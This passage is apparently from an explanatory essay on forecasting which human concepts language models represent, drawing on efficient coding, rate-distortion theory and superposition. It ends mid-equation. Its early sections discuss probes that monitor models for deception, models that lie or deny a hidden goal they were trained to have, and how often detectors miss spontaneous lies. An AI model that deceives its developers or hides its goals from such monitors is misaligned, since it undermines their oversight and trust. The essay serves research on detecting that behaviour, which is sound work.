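# Predicting Which Human Concepts a Trained Model Will Represent

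## What it means for a model to represent a concept

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. During training, it develops internal states that differ between French and German, or between a question and a command, without anyone programming in these distinctions. Because its capacity and training are limited, it encodes some distinctions well, some poorly and some not at all. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how their internal states produce their output, usually look for a concept in a model that already exists. Forecasting instead means using the training data and objective to predict which human concepts the finished model will represent. The tools for this come from theories of sensory coding, which neuroscientists developed to explain what an eye or ear with a limited number of nerve fibres should pass on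 to the brain.

The question matters in practice because developers have begun to monitor models by reading their internal states. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes small classifiers that now run in production to catch misuse, and attributes their appeal to how little extra computation they need, since they reuse numbers the model already computes. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same shift from diagnosis to active monitoring. Anthropic's pre-release audits include classifiers for traits such as deception, according to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*. Such monitors would help most with deception, because a system that misleads its developers on purpose could behave well in every test, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*,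 so its behaviour alone might never reveal the deception.

A monitor of this kind uses a simple classifier, which can detect deception only if training made the model encode it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell deceptive from honest arguments that Llama and Qwen models had written. On models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the classifiers did no better than chance. Above 7 billion they reached 70–80% accuracy, and on versions tuned for reasoning they passed 90%. The small models may not have encoded the distinction, but they also write worse arguments, which may have contained less deception to detect.

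### Activations, loss and directions

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes the result through a fixed function. The outputs are the network's *activations*. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own list of activations at every layer. The list is often thousands of numbers long, and one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

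The *training loss* measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability rises from a quarter to a half, the loss on that token falls from two bits to one. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss.

Developers train language models in two phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large set of mostly human-written documents, which produces a base model. In *post-training*, developers give the base model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer.

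A *direction* in activation space is a list of fixed weights, one for each dimension. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives a number that measures how far the current state extends along that direction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all its stories, then subtracted the average across emotions. After they removed some unrelated variation, the result for the desperate stories was the "desperate" direction.

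A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations with labelled examples. For example, a probe trained on activations from a few thousand lies and honest answers learns the direction that best separates the two. Training the probe doesn't change the model. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries. Researchers then work out what an entry stands for by examining the texts that activate it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 16,384 entries to study a model from Google's Gemma family.

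### Decodable, dedicated, used

In forecasting, a *concept* is a distinction people draw, stated as a rule that sorts cases. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network encodes, whether or not anyone has a word for it. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies more overlap with human concepts, because it holds that different learners tend to converge on the same ones.

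The rule has to be definite, or there is nothing to test. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a reply that contradicts the model's belief, which they take to be what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. By this definition, a made-up citation that the model would repeat under neutral questioning is an error, not a lie.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the meanings of "represent" into three levels. In the weakest sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be useful and in a format the system could exploit, and the strictest requires that the system actually exploit it. The weakest sense is too broad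 for a forecast. It implies that the signal leaving the retina represents which object a person is looking at, even though extracting that information takes a great deal of further processing.

A concept is *decodable*, the lowest grade worth predicting, when a simple reader such as a linear probe can recover it from the activations, including on cases the reader did not train on. A concept is *dedicated* when it has its own direction or feature. This grade has no exact counterpart in Baker and colleagues' scheme and is easy to miss. A probe might recognise passages about funerals by adding up features for grief, churches and dark clothing, even if the model has no feature for funerals. A concept is *used* when changing its representation changes the model's output in the way the concept predicts. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion directions pass this test. The researchers asked the model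 to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores for the activities. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

Freiesleben gives a similar definition, which requires that part of a model activate when instances of the concept are present, and that removing or altering that part disrupt the concept's role in the prediction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criterion that the state must also be capable of being wrong. The paper does not adopt it, but anyone monitoring a model has to consider it. If a "deception" feature is active during an honest answer, either the model has misclassified the answer or the feature never represented deception.

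A concept can be decodable without being used, as a small vision model shows. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. These networks divide the image into patches and keep a separate list of activations for each. In the final layer, a probe could read the count with high accuracy from the patches containing the objects. Yet replacing those activations with others did not change the network's answer. Presumably the count had already passed to another part of the network, and the probe was reading a leftover copy. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the object patches did change the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there. Decodability and use therefore don't imply each other, and each holds for a particular place in the network.

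Larger models behave in similar ways. Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE features and deleted groups of them while the model, instructed to deceive, answered true-or-false questions. Deleting features that had large weights in the probe but did not strongly affect the model's output changed 6% of the answers, against 1% for random features. Deleting features that did both changed up to 27%. On statements not used to select the features, the gap shrank to about 12% against 8.5%, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size. In models built for Sudoku and mazes, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found many task variables that probes could decode but whose directions mattered little more than random ones.

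A monitor can work with a concept that is merely decodable, as long as the readout stays correlated with the behaviour. But nothing in the model's mechanism guarantees that correlation, so a new situation or further training may break it. Changing the behaviour by editing the representation, by contrast, requires a concept that the model uses.

### Lies in a story and lies in a reply

Marks and colleagues print a base model's continuation of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She does not know that David wants the job too, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Predicting text like this well requires keeping track of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Novels, court reports and forum arguments contain many such cases, so pretraining could plausibly reward a representation of "this character is deceiving that one".

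"I am now misleading this user" is a different rule. It applies to the model's own reply, and whether it holds depends on facts about the model, such as what it would have answered without pressure. During ordinary pretraining, the model predicts text written by others, so almost no cases fall under the rule. Post-training does act on the model's own replies, but it rewards the replies themselves, so it favors encoding the fact that a reply misleads only if this helps the model produce replies that score better. That may well happen when graders catch and punish lies, but it is much less clear when they do not. This argument is based on what each phase of training rewards, and measurements could overturn it.

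One way they could do so is by showing that the model reuses one representation for both. Marks and colleagues view the assistant as another character whose lines the model predicts, so they expect the model to represent its deception much as it represents human deception in the pretraining text. They cite SAE features for secrecy and sycophancy that are active on human examples and induce the same behaviour in the assistant. They also warn that reused representations may simply be easier to find than new ones. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of emotion directions for whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other party. Both sets worked the same way for the user, the assistant and invented characters. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models store traits that the user or the assistant claims to have much as they store the traits of third parties.

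These results make reuse plausible, but they don't settle whether it happens for deception. An emotion often shows in the speaker's words, whereas a lie depends on a gap between the words and what the speaker believes. There is also evidence that models mark their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared a model reading its own earlier replies with the same model reading another model's replies in the same chat format. The model represented the uncertainty of its next prediction in nearly perpendicular subspaces in the two conditions, although many of these representations had no causal effect. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) treats such a mark as an offset that the network adds to its activations only when a message is its own, and notes that a model with this offset may not use it. The distinction between decodable and used representations therefore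 also applies to the "I" in "I am misleading this user".

The cleanest way to study the first-person concept is to hold the words fixed. Al Zami and colleagues collected replies consisting of exactly "I do not know the answer." Of those from Llama-3.3-70B, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it could answer, and 112 were honest. Directions built from deceptive and honest role-play mostly tracked wording, and on Llama and Qwen they were no better than random directions at separating the lies from the honest replies. A direction built by contrasting answerable with unanswerable questions separated the two on two models, narrowly on a third and not on a fourth. Even where it worked, it picked up whether the model had the answer, which is only part of what makes the reply a lie.

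Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *Telling FIBS*. They compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, although only one had been trained to have it. A probe trained mainly on falsehoods visible in the transcript scored the false denial higher than the true one in 99.5% of pairings. However, the probe was meant to detect statements the model knew were false, and the researchers deliberately did not address whether it intended to deceive. Results also depend on how the lie comes about. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the detector was almost perfect on lies that models were instructed to tell, but it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper adds that the missed lies were subtle.

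Role-play falls between the two rules. Smith and colleagues doubt whether a model that plays a deceiver on request is deceiving anyone. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who sincerely hold false beliefs. The researchers counted the characters' false statements as lies because they contradict what the assistant says by default, even though the characters are honest within the story. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed on such replies, often because the probes tracked something else, such as whether a reply followed instructions. A forecaster who makes a prediction about "deception" without stating which rule applies could claim success whether the flat-earther is classified as lying or as honest.

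### The forecast in outline

The bare idea is that a model represents a distinction when doing so saves enough loss, often enough, at a low enough cost. Let *p* be the share of predictions in which the distinction matters, *s* the average number of bits it saves when it does, and *c* the *capacity* it takes up, measured as a fraction of one dimension of activation space. The product *p* × *s* is the distinction's *importance*, the amount by which the training loss falls when the model represents it. The forecast is then that the model represents the distinction if

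*p* × *s* > *t* × *c*,

where *t* is a *threshold*, the least value per unit of capacity that still earns a feature its place.

Suppose that telling a lying character from an honest one matters in one prediction in ten thousand and saves half a bit each time, while another distinction saves two bits but matters only once in ten million. Learning to recognise the lying character then reduces the average loss 250 times as much. The model's own deception matters to almost no predictions during pretraining, so a forecast that the model will represent it has to rest on post-training or on reuse of the concept for described people.

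This hypothesis still needs to be tested. The underlying theory describes efficient codes in sensory systems, and gradient descent may never find the efficient code, or may find a different feature that gives most of the same reduction in loss. A forecast is worth testing only if it specifies in advance which rule it concerns, whose conduct the rule covers and which grade the concept will reach. The hypothesis would fail if models represented rare, unrewarded distinctions as cleanly as common, well-rewarded ones.

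## How efficient coding and rate-distortion theory decide what a limited code keeps

The threshold *t* in this forecast comes from the study of codes with limited resources. Efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, mostly concerns how finely a sense organ should resolve the values of one quantity, such as brightness. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of Claude Shannon's information theory, concerns how a code should divide its bits among several quantities and which ones it should leave out. Forecasting concepts depends mainly on rate-distortion theory, but efficient coding has had more experimental tests.

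### From the retina to a general principle

In 1959 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that the retina removes redundancy from visual input so that a limited number of nerve fibres can carry as much new information as possible. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so if each fibre carried the brightness of a single point, it would mostly repeat the signal in the fibre beside it. In 1961 he extended the argument to sensory relays throughout the nervous system (recounted in Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026). *Binary Sparse Codes*, the 2026 paper, also cites a 1998 estimate that sending one bit across a chemical synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and that sending it as spikes takes one to ten million.

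Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich later extended the theory to include noise. The best filter removes the correlations between neighbouring points when the signal is strong, but averages those points when the noise is much stronger than the signal. As the light dims, real retinal cells change in the same way.

Simon Laughlin ran an early quantitative test on blowflies in 1981. He measured how often different contrasts occur in the fly's natural surroundings, then recorded the responses of large monopolar cells to sudden changes in contrast. These cells receive their input from the photoreceptors. Their response curve closely matched the cumulative distribution of the contrasts, which gives the share of contrasts below each value. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* calls the match remarkable because the prediction has no free parameters and comes entirely from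 scene statistics.

### Why frequent values get finer resolution

The cumulative curve follows from a short argument. Suppose a cell's response runs from 0 to 1, and noise of a fixed size in the read-out means that later cells can tell only *M* levels apart. The response then carries at most log₂ *M* bits, and it carries that many only if all *M* levels occur equally often. (If one level occurred nearly all the time, observing it would tell the later cells almost nothing.) So each level has to cover a share 1/*M* of the inputs. The only rising curve that does this for every *M* is the cumulative distribution itself:

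*g*(*x*) = the probability that an input is at most *x*.

The slope of this curve at *x* is the probability density *p*(*x*). Since neighbouring levels lie 1/*M* apart, the smallest change in the input that moves the response by one level is

Δ*x* ≈ 1 / (*M* × *p*(*x*)).

Where inputs are twice as common, the cell can resolve differences half as large. For example, if the cell has eight response levels, a narrow band of contrasts that contains half of all inputs gets four of them, and the rest of the range gets the other four.

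Most sensory quantities reach the brain through many cells, each of which responds to a narrow range of values. In 2014, Deep Ganguli and Eero Simoncelli worked out the best arrangement for such a population by fixing the number of cells and the total number of spikes, then maximising a lower bound on the information the population transmits. One more cell near the value *s* raises this bound by an amount proportional to *p*(*s*)/*d*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of the input and *d*(*s*) is the density of cells already there, so extra cells add less where cells are already dense. The best arrangement makes this ratio the same everywhere, which means the density of cells must be proportional to *p*(*s*). The smallest difference an observer can detect is then proportional to 1/*p*(*s*), as it was for the single cell.

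Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, compared these predictions with data on acoustic frequency, modulation frequency, and the orientation, spatial frequency and speed of visual patterns. They used large collections of sounds and photographs to estimate how often each value occurs, then predicted how narrow a range of values each cell responds to and how well people discriminate between values. They fitted only the overall scale of each curve to the data. In the four data sets that recorded the cells' response ranges, the predictions accounted for 40% to 69% of the variance, which was at least 93% as much as the best-fitting power law explained with two more free parameters. The weakest case was speed. Natural speeds are hard to measure, so the researchers used the theory to infer their distribution from human performance.

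### From 1/*n* inputs to Weber's law

Many quantities follow Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference is a fixed proportion of the quantity. Someone who can just tell 10 dots from 12 can just tell 100 from 120. Efficient coding yields this law if small values are more common than large ones in a particular way. Suppose that numbers between 1 and *N* occur with a frequency proportional to 1/*n*. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, the density is 1/(*n* ln *N*), and adding it up from 1 to *n* gives the response curve

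*g*(*n*) = ln *n* / ln *N*.

The code is logarithmic. With *M* levels for the range from 1 to *N*, its smallest detectable difference is Δ*n* ≈ *n* ln *N* / *M*, so Δ*n*/*n* is the same for every *n*. If 30 levels cover the range from 1 to 1,000, ten cover 1 to 10, ten cover 10 to 100 and ten cover 100 to 1,000. One level extends from 10 to about 12.6, and another from 100 to about 126.

### Rate, distortion and the threshold

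The cumulative-distribution rule applies once a code has committed itself to a quantity. Whether to encode the quantity at all is a question for rate-distortion theory. Let *X* be the input, *Z* the compressed version, and *d*(*x*, *z*) the cost of having *z* in place of *x*. The rate-distortion function is the smallest number of bits *Z* must carry about *X* if the average cost is to stay at or below *D*:

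*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*; *Z*), subject to E[*d*(*X*, *Z*)] ≤ *D*.

Here *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about *X* from knowing *Z*. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* that one can also reverse the definition and ask for the lowest distortion possible with a given number of bits. This form is more natural for a network whose size is already fixed.

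The rate-distortion function has a simple formula when *X* follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ² and distortion is measured by squared error. With no bits, the best strategy is to always guess the mean, which gives an expected squared error of σ². Each additional bit cuts the lowest achievable error to a quarter of its previous value, so *R*(*D*) = ½ log₂(σ²/*D*) for any *D* below σ².

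Now let the input consist of several independent Gaussian components with different variances. If component *i* currently has error *Dᵢ*, a small increase in its rate removes error at about 1.39 × *Dᵢ* per bit. Extra bits therefore do most good where the remaining error is largest, and shifting bits towards those components lowers the total until every encoded component has the same error, θ. A component with a variance below θ gets nothing, because even its first fraction of a bit would remove less error than the same fraction would elsewhere. In symbols,

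*Dᵢ* = min(σᵢ², θ) and *Rᵢ* = max(0, ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ)).

Information theorists call this reverse water-filling and call θ the water level. θ sets the forecast's threshold because an extra bit reduces error at a rate of about 1.39 × θ per bit, and a component whose error would fall more slowly than that gets no bits. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) describes the two extremes. When large errors are allowed, only the component with the largest variance receives any bits. When errors must be very small, all components receive bits and end up with equal errors.

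### An example with three readings

For example, a weather station might transmit temperature, wind and humidity using an average of two bits per report. The readings are independent and Gaussian, with variances of 16, 4 and 1 in suitable units, which puts the threshold at 2. Temperature gets ½ log₂(16/2) = 1.5 bits and wind gets ½ log₂(4/2) = 0.5 bits. Humidity's variance is below the threshold, so it gets no bits and the receiver uses the average humidity every time.

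A larger budget would let the code keep humidity. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) states the general condition that all components are active when the allowed error per component is no greater than the smallest variance. The weather station meets this condition at three bits, where the threshold falls to 1, and any larger budget gives humidity a positive rate.

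The code can also include humidity again without using more bits. Suppose the receiver stores grain, which spoils in damp air, so squared errors in humidity matter eight times as much as the same errors in temperature or wind. Weighting humidity errors by 8 has the same effect on the allocation as multiplying humidity's variance by 8, so the effective variances are now 16, 4 and 8. With two bits to divide, the threshold must satisfy ½ log₂(16 × 4 × 8 / θ³) = 2, which gives θ³ = 32 and θ ≈ 3.17.

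| Budget and weights | Threshold | Temperature | Wind | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits, equal weights | 2 | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 6 bits, equal weights | 0.25 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 bits, humidity errors × 8 | 3.17 | 1.17 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.67 bits |

The weather is the same in every row, and only the bit budget and the weights on errors differ. With a two-bit budget, changing the weights raises humidity's share from nothing to a third. Temperature and wind each lose a third of a bit, which is two thirds of what wind had. Any weight above 2 on humidity errors would have been enough for humidity to get some bits.

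### Whose errors count

In a language model, the training loss takes the place of the grain merchant's prices. Leaving a distinction out of the activations makes predictions worse, and the resulting increase in loss, measured in bits, is the importance *p* × *s* of the forecast. Safety researchers may care a great deal whether a reply is a lie or an honest mistake, but their concern affects how the model allocates its limited capacity only if it changes the training text or the rewards.

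Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby (2007) raised this problem for brains in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*. Shannon had deliberately left meaning out of information theory, so maximising information alone treats all bits as equally valuable, but an animal has to favour some bits over others. Bialek and colleagues proposed that an organism should maximise the information its internal state carries about the future, for a fixed amount of information about the past, since only information about the future can improve its actions. Next-token prediction has a similar form, with the text so far as the past and the following token as the future. But the usual training loss has no explicit penalty for information about the past, so any limit has to come from the network and its training.

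Arumugam and colleagues describe a similar choice in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. If distortion measures the error in action values estimated from a simplified model of the environment, the model can leave out every detail that does not affect those values. It can therefore keep one detail and leave out another with the same variance.

Applying the rule to language models is an extrapolation, because features of text are neither Gaussian nor independent and the loss is not a squared error. The formula also describes a limit that codes approach only by compressing long runs of inputs together, so a rate such as 0.17 bits has no direct counterpart in the activations at a single token. A language model could plausibly still keep the distinctions that reduce its loss most for the capacity they use, and drop those below some cut-off.

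### A logarithmic code for numbers in language models

Numbers in text come close to the 1/*n* pattern, so language models can be used to test the cumulative-distribution rule. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a public collection of web pages as a stand-in for training data. Cacioli counted six million occurrences of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in it and found that their frequency falls roughly as 1/*n*^0.77. Cacioli then placed 26 numbers from this range in short sentences and recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In a logarithmic code, 100 and 200 should lie as far apart as 10 and 20, while in a linear code they should lie ten times as far apart.

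In both models, logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 16 upper layers, for durations and distances as well as plain numbers. At Llama's best layers for numbers, it explained 83–88% of the variation in distance between representations, against 14–32% for linear spacing. A version of Llama without post-training had the same geometry, so pretraining is enough to produce it.

The evidence that this spacing comes from efficient coding is weaker. Cacioli did not retrain a model on text with different number frequencies, so the study shows only that the frequencies and the geometry are correlated. The models also compress numbers more than efficient coding predicts. If frequencies fall as 1/*n*^0.77, the cumulative distribution grows roughly as *n*^0.23, but the exponent that best fitted the models was about 0.01, which is almost a pure logarithm. Cacioli suggests that numbers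 share the activation space with everything else the model represents, which may favour stronger compression.

Cacioli registered three main predictions before collecting data, and only the one about geometry held in both models. Another was that accuracy in comparing quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" would depend on their ratio. This held in Llama, which needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart. That figure, the Weber fraction, is within the human range of 10–25%, though its margin of error is wide. In Mistral, the absolute difference predicted accuracy better than the ratio did. The remaining prediction, that activations would separate neighbouring small numbers more sharply than neighbouring large ones, held for numbers in Llama but not in Mistral. Both models scored at chance when comparing durations or distances, perhaps because the questions mixed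 units, as in "1 year" and "200 days".

The clearest logarithmic spacing also had little effect on the models' answers. Shifting Llama's activations along the magnitude direction at layer 5, where the spacing was less regular, changed its comparisons about four times as much as shifting them along random directions. At layer 23, where the spacing was most regular, it changed them only 1.2 times as much. Even at layer 5, the average change in probability was under three percentage points. Efficient coding was therefore good at predicting what can be decoded from the model, but much less good at predicting what the model uses.

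### Capacity and the sense of number

A direct test of rate-distortion theory has to vary the number of bits in the code. D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They trained the network to minimize reconstruction error plus a penalty that holds the information in the code at a chosen capacity. They trained versions at 14 capacities, from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), on 50,000 images, each containing 1 to 50 black squares. They estimate that an ideal code would need about 511 nats to record the position and size of every square in the images with the most squares.

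This loss has no term for counting, but a linear reader could still use the code to tell whether an image had more or fewer than 25 squares. Its precision rose with capacity along a smooth power law, with the Weber fraction falling from 0.39 at 50 nats to 0.11 at 5,000. At 50 nats, the reader failed when all the squares in an image were very small, which suggests that the low-capacity code partly recorded other visual properties that usually vary with number.

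D'Amato and colleagues also added a penalty for miscounting to the loss, which lowered the Weber fraction from 0.39 to 0.25 at 50 nats and from 0.11 to 0.05 at 5,000 nats. As in the grain merchant example, the same capacity gave a more precise record of number once errors in number were penalized. Capacity still mattered a great deal, since the 50-nat network trained with the penalty was less precise than the 5,000-nat network trained without it.

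One result fits the efficient-coding account of Weber's law poorly. All numbers from 1 to 50 were equally common in training, so the cumulative-distribution rule, applied to number, predicts equal precision throughout the range. But errors grew steadily with the number of squares, even at 5,000 nats, far above the estimated 511. Weber-like behaviour alone therefore does not show that a code has adapted to 1/*n* inputs. One possible explanation is that the network was encoding images rather than numbers, so the distribution of numbers was not the relevant one. Forecasts based on how common a concept is may likewise fail when the network is encoding something else that includes the concept.

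### A visual network built from variance alone

If codes favour whatever varies most, it matters whether people recognise those features. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built an 11-layer image network without labels or gradient descent. Each layer applies fixed filters for edges and coarse structure, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the data vary most, and keeps only the leading ones. For squared error, this is a crude form of reverse water-filling, which keeps the components with the largest variance and discards the rest.

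The network learned from 10,000 photographs. People then saw 24 images that strongly activated one unit in the last layer, or 24 from the opposite extreme, and chose which of two other sets matched. They were right 87% of the time for this network, 68% for an untrained network, and 96% for one that learned from a million labelled images. Accuracy was 60% when only the last layer used principal components, so the result depended on repeating the compression at every layer. People also recognised the higher-variance units faster, with a correlation of 0.37 between a unit's variance rank and reaction time.

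This supports the idea that a code chosen for variance contains features that make sense to people. Predicting which concepts a network will represent requires the reverse inference, from a distinction people draw to a feature in the network, and the experiment is weaker evidence for that. Passi and colleagues tested only the 50 units with the highest variance, and they did not start from a list of human concepts and check which were missing. They also found that the network needed training with labels to classify objects well. Presumably, some distinctions that matter for naming objects account for little of the variation between photographs, so the network needs a loss that rewards learning them.

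### Can any code be called efficient?

A sceptic could still argue that researchers can call almost any code "efficient" by choosing a suitable goal and cost. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) gives an example in which any of three codes, if found in an animal, could be called optimal. Two quantities each start with a standard deviation of 10. The first code leaves standard deviations of 1 and 10, the second leaves 2 and 7, and the third leaves 5 and 5. If the goal is to maximise information, which for Gaussian quantities means minimising the product of the two standard deviations, the first code is best, although it ignores one quantity completely. If the goal is to minimise their sum, the second is best. If the goal is to minimise the sum of their squares, the third is best.

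This happens with real data from the blowfly. For about forty years, Laughlin's cells were the standard evidence that neurons maximise information. Park and Pillow refitted his ten data points with codes that minimise the average of the error raised to some power. A power of ½ fitted best, and was typically off by 0.015 on a response scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 for the information-maximising code. For a different blowfly neuron, which responds to motion, the best power was 5.75 or 8.5, depending on which distribution of inputs they assumed. They accept that several combinations of goal and constraint may explain the same code equally well, and they do not claim that the best-fitting powers reveal what the motion neuron is for.

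Efficient coding makes testable claims if researchers fix the goal and the constraints before looking at the code. Two of Cacioli's three main predictions, for example, turned out to be false. Researchers can also compare rival goals under the same constraints. Ganguli and Simoncelli found that a population optimised for discrimination performance matched their data far less well than one optimised for information. Support can come from outside the data too. Park and Pillow cite work by Schaffner and colleagues, who asked which code would earn an animal the most reward over repeated choices and arrived at the same power of ½ without assuming that neurons maximise information.

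The loss is easier to identify for artificial networks than for brains. Nobody knows what loss a fly's eye minimises, but developers specify a language model's loss, and anyone with access to the training text can count how often a distinction matters. The limited resource is harder to identify. Park and Pillow doubt that a limit on mutual information is a realistic constraint even for a neuron, and bits may not be the scarce resource in a language model either. Features can share dimensions of activation space through superposition, and gradient descent may favour common features even in a network with spare capacity. A forecaster therefore has to choose a measure of resource use, estimate the threshold on concepts outside the forecast, and then keep both fixed. If the model cleanly represents a concept that fell below the threshold, the forecast was wrong, and finding a new loss that justifies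 representing the concept would support the sceptic's objection that the loss can be chosen to fit the result.

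## How a network divides limited capacity among features

To apply a threshold to a language model, a forecaster needs a unit for the capacity that features compete for. Interpretability researchers usually count dimensions of activation space. A layer with 4,000 activations has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and text may contain far more distinctions worth encoding. Researchers have studied this shortage by training very small networks on known, artificial features. In such a network, a feature may have its own dimension, share dimensions with other features, or be left out.

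### A network that compresses its input

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of numbers into a shorter list and then restore it. Each number stands for one feature. In any training example, a feature is absent (value 0) with probability *S*, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the feature values *x* by a matrix *W* to get a smaller number of hidden activations *h*, then uses the same matrix in reverse to estimate the original values:

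*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. Column *i* of the matrix, *Wᵢ*, is the direction that stands for feature *i*. Training minimises the average of

*L* = Σ *Iᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′)²,

where *Iᵢ* sets how much an error in feature *i* costs. Elhage and colleagues call this weight the feature's importance. It is narrower than the importance *p* × *s* in the forecast, because it leaves out how often the feature occurs.

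In a network with two hidden dimensions and five features of unequal importance, the number of features represented depended on sparsity, the fraction of the time each feature was absent. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*.

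The price of superposition is interference: reading one feature also picks up part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with it. Without the ReLU, the loss has roughly the form

*L* ~ Σ *Iᵢ* (1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σ *Iⱼ* (*Wᵢ*·*Wⱼ*)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Representing another feature lowers the first sum, and overlap raises the second. In such a linear network, the extra interference always costs at least as much as the extra feature saves, so it never pays to exceed the number of dimensions. The ReLU changes the balance by turning negative interference into zero. Two features that point in opposite directions then do no harm to each other as long as only one is present.

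*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature has value 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. If the network stores only one feature and always reports the other as absent, its expected squared error is *p*. If it stores them as +1 and −1, it recovers both correctly unless they occur together, in which case they cancel and it loses both, so its expected error is 2*p*². For features present 5% of the time, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005.

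In the same example, a linear probe can recover at most half the variance of either feature from the shared dimension, however rare the two features are, while a probe with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variance. A low score from a linear probe therefore need not mean that the network lacks the feature.

Elhage and colleagues also mapped the outcomes for two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's weight from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often the features occurred from always to 1% of the time. The map had three regions with sharp borders, in which the network dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension. A feature that shares a dimension still has its own direction, so it can count as dedicated in the three-grade scheme, but it is subject to interference.

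### Capacity as a share of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned these outcomes into an allocation problem. They define the capacity of feature *i* as

*Cᵢ* = (*Wᵢ*·*Wᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*Wᵢ*·*Wⱼ*)²,

where the sum includes feature *i* itself. The numerator measures the feature's own signal, and the denominator adds the interference from all the others. A direction at right angles to every other has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has ½, and each corner of the pentagon has ⅖. A feature with no direction has 0. In a layer with *D* dimensions, the capacities can never add up to more than *D*.

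Training then has to solve, at least approximately, the problem

minimise *L*(*C*₁, …, *C_N*), subject to 0 ≤ *Cᵢ* ≤ 1 and Σ *Cᵢ* ≤ *D*,

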